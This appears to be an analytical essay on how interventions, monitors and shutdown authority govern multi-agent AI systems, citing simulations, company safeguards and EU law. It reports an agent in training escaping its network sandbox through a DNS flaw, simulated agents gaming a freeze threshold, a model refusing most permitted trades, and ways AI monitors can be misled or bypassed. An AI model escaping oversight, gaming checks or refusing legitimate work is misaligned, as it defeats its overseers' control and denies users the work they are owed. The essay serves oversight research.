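Nguyen and colleagues proved that the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to the amount that tips agents into cooperating. An institution that can't afford that amount should therefore usually offer no reward. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) also found that the incentives that maximise welfare differ greatly from those that minimise cost or maximise cooperation.

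Punishment did worse than reward in the 2026 model. The best punishment was often zero, and the example where it was positive needed a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating. With 100 agents, reward beats an equally efficient punishment whenever at least about 9% of the spending takes effect. But when the institution in this model spends money to punish a defector, the defector loses payoff and nobody receives anything, whereas the charge of 27 in the ten-agent game only transfers tokens. The result therefore counts more against sanctions that destroy value, such as suspensions, than against fines that compensate somebody.

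Agents that punish one another destroy value in the same way. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), agents could punish defectors or reward cooperators at their own expense. Punishment raised cooperation most, but reward did more for welfare. *Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and argues that designers should aim for welfare rather than cooperation, because hidden losses often keep the two from rising together.

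One hidden cost is finding out who cooperated. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, modelled a government that taxes agents and pays a bonus to those it identifies as cooperators. Each agent plays four Prisoner's Dilemmas a round. If a fraction *f* of agents cooperate and the government classifies each agent correctly with probability *p*, the smallest bonus that makes cooperating as profitable as defecting is

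4 × (1 + *f*) / (2*p* − 1)

When half the agents cooperate, the bonus must be 6 if identification is perfect and 12 if it is 75% accurate. At 75% accuracy, a quarter of the defectors also collect the bonus. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that perfect cooperation is impossible once the government has to pay for identification from the same budget as the bonus. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that the cost of identification rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

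The paper's comparison of policies is more useful for live intervention. A government that reduced its accuracy as cooperation rose ended up with either no cooperation or about 35%, depending on where it started. A government that kept improving its accuracy while anyone defected reached a high and stable level of cooperation, though identification was free in that comparison. Defectors gain more when there are more cooperators to exploit, so an intervener that relaxes its monitoring because the system looks healthy may cause cooperation to fall again.

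### What each lever did in SWARM

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the losses caused by several interventions in a simulator called SWARM. Agents propose interactions to one another, and each interaction has a hidden label, either beneficial or harmful. A program estimates the probability that an interaction is beneficial from signs such as task progress and the amount of work redone. Toxicity is the average estimated probability of harm among the interactions that agents accept. They varied one intervention at a time, with five runs per setting.

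| Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for expected harm, from none to full | 0.315 → 0.315 | 262 → −68 |
| Transaction tax, from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136 → 72 |
| Chance of an audit, from 0 to 50% | 0.299 → 0.300 | 112 → 107 |
| Reputation lost each period, from 0 to 30% | 0.292 → 0.303 | 118 → 108 |
| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen, from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147 → 109 |
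| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen, from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 109 → 38 |

Only the freeze made the system noticeably safer. Tightening it from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced welfare by about 14 units for each 0.01 drop in toxicity, a rough ratio for this system. Tightening it further lowered welfare and raised toxicity.

Most of the large apparent welfare loss from the harm charge comes from how SWARM counts welfare. Its welfare figure leaves out harm to outsiders until the agents have to pay for it, and the agents follow fixed scripts, so they do the same harm at every rate. Both parties to an interaction pay the charge, so if they face the same rate, as the figures imply, a full charge makes them pay for twice the harm in total. The harm comes to about 165, so welfare with outsiders included is about 97 at every rate.

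Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict governance cut welfare by 40% compared with an ungoverned baseline, while toxicity stayed at 0.300. The two scenarios aren't directly comparable, because the strict one had different payoffs and included an adversarial agent and an extra opportunist. The governance may even have helped, since toxicity was no higher despite the worse mix of agents.

In one simulated scenario, some agents gamed the fixed freeze threshold by deliberately staying just on the permitted side of it. Welfare was 355, the highest of the seven scenarios, but toxicity rose to 0.353 and no run met all the success criteria. Agents could game a floor in the same way.

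### Costs that totals hide

Welfare can stay the same while the burden shifts to agents that did nothing wrong. The monitor described earlier catches half of all offenders and wrongly fines 5% of honest agents. With one offender among ten agents, it fines 0.5 offenders and 0.45 honest agents per round on average, so nearly half of the agents it fines are innocent. Refunds on appeal would help. If reviewers overturned every wrongful fine and upheld the rest, a smaller fine would also be enough to deter offenders. But guilty owners would appeal too, so reviewers could face about one case per round for every ten agents. Refunds also don't bring back customers an owner lost during a suspension.

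Mistakes may affect some agents more than others. Alqithami warns that blame could depend on how much an agent can observe or how much computing power it has, and so indirectly on who owns it. For example, an agent on slow hardware might learn of a new rate limit two seconds late and break it more often than a faster agent with identical instructions. As a safeguard, Alqithami proposes that auditors compare responsibility scores across groups. The auditors would need to know who is behind each agent, which would reduce privacy somewhat. Giving slow agents more leeway would also allow some harm.

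Useful cooperation can look like collusion. SWARM has a lever that penalises pairs of agents with unusual patterns of interaction, and two agents that work well together might trigger it. The 2026 study of peer incentives examined institutions that penalise agents who punish others as vigilantes, or agents who reward others as bribers. These penalties reduced both cooperation and welfare, and penalising defectors directly was the only punishment that worked consistently. An intervener can protect useful cooperation by acting on damage, such as higher prices for customers, instead of on coordination itself, but a cartel can then operate until the damage becomes measurable.

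Agents may also avoid risks worth taking. Suppose an action would gain users 10, but a monitor wrongly flags it 20% of the time and the fine is 60. The expected fine is 12, which is more than the gain, so an agent that pays its own fines does nothing. Alqithami proposes letting a person override the system after a warning, but useful work stops unless that person is available and responds quickly.

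Too little enforcement can also cause excessive caution. In a SWARM market with deceptive participants, the older model GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades, and removing the fines would not have increased trading.

Most of these safeguards depend on logs, and a full record of an assistant's actions can reveal its user's health, finances or business plans. Somebody may also later use the record for another purpose. Alqithami's design replaces the records with digests, short codes that can verify a record but not reproduce it. It also gives agents pseudonyms and keeps the table that links these to real identities in escrow, where regulators can access it. Operators should assess the privacy risks before they start and delete the raw data once they have stored the digests.

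Deleting records makes mistakes harder to correct. A digest can prove that nobody altered a record, but a reviewer can't use it to see what an agent had read before it acted, and that information often reveals which step was responsible. Keeping encrypted originals until the appeal deadline passes seems a reasonable compromise, although it lengthens the period in which stolen keys could expose users' data.

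### Interventions that improve both

Sometimes there is no trade-off, as when the clamp in Alqithami's resource game beat penalties on every measure. Removing an ineffective intervention can also improve both welfare and safety. In SWARM, removing the transaction tax raised welfare and slightly lowered toxicity.

In the study of peer incentives, an institution substantially raised both cooperation and welfare by rewarding agents that punished defectors or rewarded cooperators. Rewarding agents just for cooperating made little difference.

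A follow-up experiment by Aiersilan and Savitt produced the largest joint improvement in toxicity and welfare. They combined the full harm charge with an acceptance threshold that adapted during the run, so the system could reject more bad interactions. Compared with a fixed threshold, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%.

SWARM's standard payoffs suggest why blocking an interaction can improve both safety and welfare. A beneficial interaction gives its two parties a combined payoff of 2, while a harmful one takes 1 from them and 2 from outsiders. An interaction with a 50% chance of being beneficial is therefore worth an average of 0.5 to the parties and −1 to outsiders, so blocking it reduces the parties' output but raises total welfare. When outsiders are counted, any interaction with less than a 60% chance of being beneficial loses value on average, and blocking it improves both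 safety and welfare.

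## Who may intervene, and who can overrule the intervener?

Blocking a harmful interaction can improve safety and welfare, but someone needs the authority to block it. Advocates of automatic intervention want software to act alone, because agents can exchange thousands of messages while a person reads the first alert. Advocates of human approval reply that software can apply a wrong rule to every agent within seconds, with nobody accountable for the decision. A person can notice when a rule doesn't fit the case and explain the decision, but may decide too late.

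In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped only after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after a person had begun checking. OpenAI's research systems now stop a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

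### Automatic holds, human decisions

A middle arrangement lets software impose a temporary hold and leaves lasting measures to people. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *h* the harm per minute that a hold prevents if it is, and *c* the useful work lost per minute. Holding the agents until a person has reviewed the case is worthwhile on average if

*q* × *h* > *c*

The length of the review doesn't affect this condition, because the harm prevented and the work lost both grow with it. If a halt loses 100 of work a minute and prevents 900 of harm a minute, it is worthwhile when *q* is above 11%. But a longer review makes either mistake worse. Over two and a half hours, a false halt would lose 15,000 of work, and failing to halt a real problem would allow 135,000 of harm.

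If harm is rare, the chance that an alarm is genuine will often be below the 11% needed to justify a halt. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful run but also flags 2.4% of harmless ones, the rate that Zhang and colleagues achieved. Only about 4% of its alarms are then genuine, so halting after each one would lose more than it saved. A rate limit that loses 10 a minute and prevents harm of 300 is worthwhile if more than 3.3% of alarms are genuine. At 4%, software should therefore slow the agents at once and let a person decide whether to halt them. An automatic halt makes sense if the alarm is more reliable or the harm is irreversible.

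The arrangement also needs rules for ending a hold:

- **Expiry.** If nobody reviews a hold in time, it must either lapse or continue. Lapsing suits a rate limit on a minor overload. Where a restart could do irreversible damage, the hold should continue, but each extension should go to a more senior person so that neglect doesn't make it permanent.
- **Release.** A halted agent can't misbehave, so a clean record during a halt is no evidence that the fault has gone. As in the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose, somebody should find and contain the cause first, and then restart a few agents under observation.
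- **Appeal.** The owner should see the evidence and be able to take the case to somebody who didn't order the hold. That reviewer needs the power to lift it, correct the agent's record and award compensation. A platform could keep any fine in a separate account until the appeal ends.

### Current practice at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For research, OpenAI has built a central halting system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

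The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the process:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

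The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. The check runs in shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. Disabling Control Room therefore can't let a dangerous job keep running, but one fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research.

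Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room stops only the model's output, so if an agent has already started an ordinary program on another company's computer, that program keeps running. A person or monitor must also identify which jobs belong to a harmful pattern, and the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop them. In the September incident, two and a half hours passed before the job stopped, and 35 seconds would have been about 0.4% of that time.

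The people who can overrule these decisions mostly work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These evaluations should make a badly designed intervener harder to hide, but evaluating a halting system does not by itself give the evaluators authority over it.

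Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown. *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a public consultation on the draft. The code should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It binds Microsoft's own models but not other developers' models that Microsoft hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*).

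A model trained to accept shutdown would do so wherever it ran, whereas Control Room works only on OpenAI's infrastructure. But training can fail, and Control Room doesn't need the model's cooperation. Accepting shutdown also doesn't help detect collective harm. Ten agents that would all stop on request could still overload a service until somebody made the request. If agents accepted such requests from anyone, a competitor could shut them down, so they need a way to verify that the person making the request has the authority to do so.

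### When nobody commands every agent

The authority to intervene is clear when one company owns all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of shared governance and examines who can act at each.

| Level | Example | Who governs the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | A company's internal claims-processing system | One organisation, which can act on every agent |
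| Federated | A marketplace shared by several organisations | The members, under agreed rules; none can act alone on the whole system |
| Open | Agents dealing with strangers on the internet | No central authority, though many bodies may govern parts of it |

The controls that an organisation can apply by itself shrink at each level. In a federated system, the members must therefore agree in advance on who can order a halt. One option is a vote. Suppose five firms share a marketplace, and each votes for a halt 80% of the time if a harm is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If they judge independently, the number of votes required has a large effect:

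| Votes needed | Chance of a halt if the harm is real | Chance of a halt if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

Now suppose two of the five profit from the harm and always vote against a halt. If a halt needs three votes, the chance of stopping a real harm falls from 94% to 51%. If it needs two, the chance is still 90%. The members could therefore let two votes start a short hold and require three to extend it, once an investigation has given everyone better evidence. They could also exclude suspected firms from the second vote. But if all five rely on the same monitoring tool, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and extra votes will add less protection than the table suggests.

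The hardest case for an intervener is an owner that refuses an order to stop, but Reid and colleagues deliberately don't examine cases where people break the agreed rules. The operator of a shared platform can still cancel the agent's credentials and refuse its transactions. In an open environment, the agent can transact elsewhere. An organisation can restrict its own agents in such an environment, for instance by narrowing the tasks they may perform, but this gives it no power over other agents. Reid and colleagues aim to identify such gaps for policymakers and make no policy recommendations.

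### Separating rules, action and judgment

Even if the members agree on an intervener, they may not trust it to write the rules, apply them and hear complaints about itself. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes separating such powers among AI agents. His main concern is that an agent in existing systems can plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. He would assign these functions to three independent branches:

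- **Legislation** sets the task and its limits in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that no single participant can change.
- **Execution** performs the task within those limits, on protected hardware that can prove which software it ran.
- **Adjudication** checks the work before the system releases a result or takes an irreversible step. It sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs through rules on the blockchain.

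Execution here means doing the work. Separate enforcement agents collect the logs, and another institution imposes sanctions, such as suspending payments or confiscating a deposit. A political body can then change the rules in response to the case. Ruan also separates overseers from the agents they oversee, to make it harder for those agents to capture the institution that governs them.

Separating the branches would help against an intervener that abuses its power, because it couldn't rewrite a rule to justify a penalty. It helps less when the rule is wrong. Suppose the rule in the ten-agent game bans all withholding. An honest judge would uphold a fine on the urgent agent, even though welfare is higher when that agent keeps its tokens. The judge would need the power to make exceptions, or the rule-makers would need to hear about such cases. The branches may also share blind spots if they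 all run on the same language model, and checking results before release causes delay.

Ruan illustrates the design with a detailed case study of international payments, but it has not been put into practice. He works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes the blockchain system that the proposal uses, so an independent test would be especially valuable. He also acknowledges that further theoretical work must establish when participants would have reason to accept the Judicial DAO's decisions as legitimate.

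### AI interveners that misbehave

AI agents that intervene can cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent. An often-feared form of this appeared in two simulations built with Concordia, a software library inspired by tabletop role-playing games. The first had twelve agents with cooperative goals, including one assigned to draft policy, one to settle disputes and one to detect fraud. Within two steps, an agent reported signs that timestamps in an audit log had been tampered with. A phishing campaign also targeted engineers to steal security keys, although no instruction had mentioned corruption.

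The second simulation gave agents the roles of national institutions. The tax authority's investigation conflicted with the account of a whistleblower whom the data protection authority was shielding. Both authorities acted within their roles, but the conflict paralysed decision-making. Later, a leaked recording led to protests that kept investigators from reaching evidence at a port, and the police moved officers from collecting evidence to controlling the crowd.

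This is very weak evidence about how often AI interveners go wrong. It comes from only two simulations, with no comparison group and no count of incidents over repeated runs. Nobody established which agent, if any, had tampered with the log or sent the phishing messages. A language model asked to continue a story about investigators may invent something to investigate. The gridlock is more believable, because two institutions with overlapping powers can block each other without either misbehaving.

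The experiments in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* and those by Shi and colleagues are better evidence that others can sway AI monitors and planners. An AI intervener that can halt a system is therefore an attractive target, since an attacker that misleads it can shut down the whole system.

A sensible precaution is to limit what an AI intervener can do by itself. Like the enforcer in *Institutional AI*, it could choose only from a fixed list of measures, such as short holds. It would be unable to change its rules, extend its holds or delete its logs. A monitor built on a different model could check its decisions, and a named person could revoke its powers.

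### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. The organisations must also suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk.

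Most of these duties were originally due to apply under the Act from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These duties apply to each high-risk system, not to interactions between separate systems. If one provider sold a team of agents as a single product for managing a power grid, the stop function would probably have to cover the whole team. But if ten companies each supplied an agent to the same market, Article 14 wouldn't give anyone the power to stop all ten. Ordinary retail pricing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a cartel of pricing agents could fall outside Article 14 entirely.

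The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. Such a restriction could stop agents belonging to many owners if they all ran on the same model, but a regulatory procedure is too slow to stop a cascade.

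Since 2018, EU financial rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function, which can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Their monitoring must also generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. These duties cover only the firm's own trading, but exchanges must be able to halt or restrict everyone's trading after a sharp price move. An exchange can do this without deciding which firm caused the move, so this duty applies to collective behaviour. However, it covers only trading on that exchange, and a cartel that kept prices steady wouldn't trigger it.
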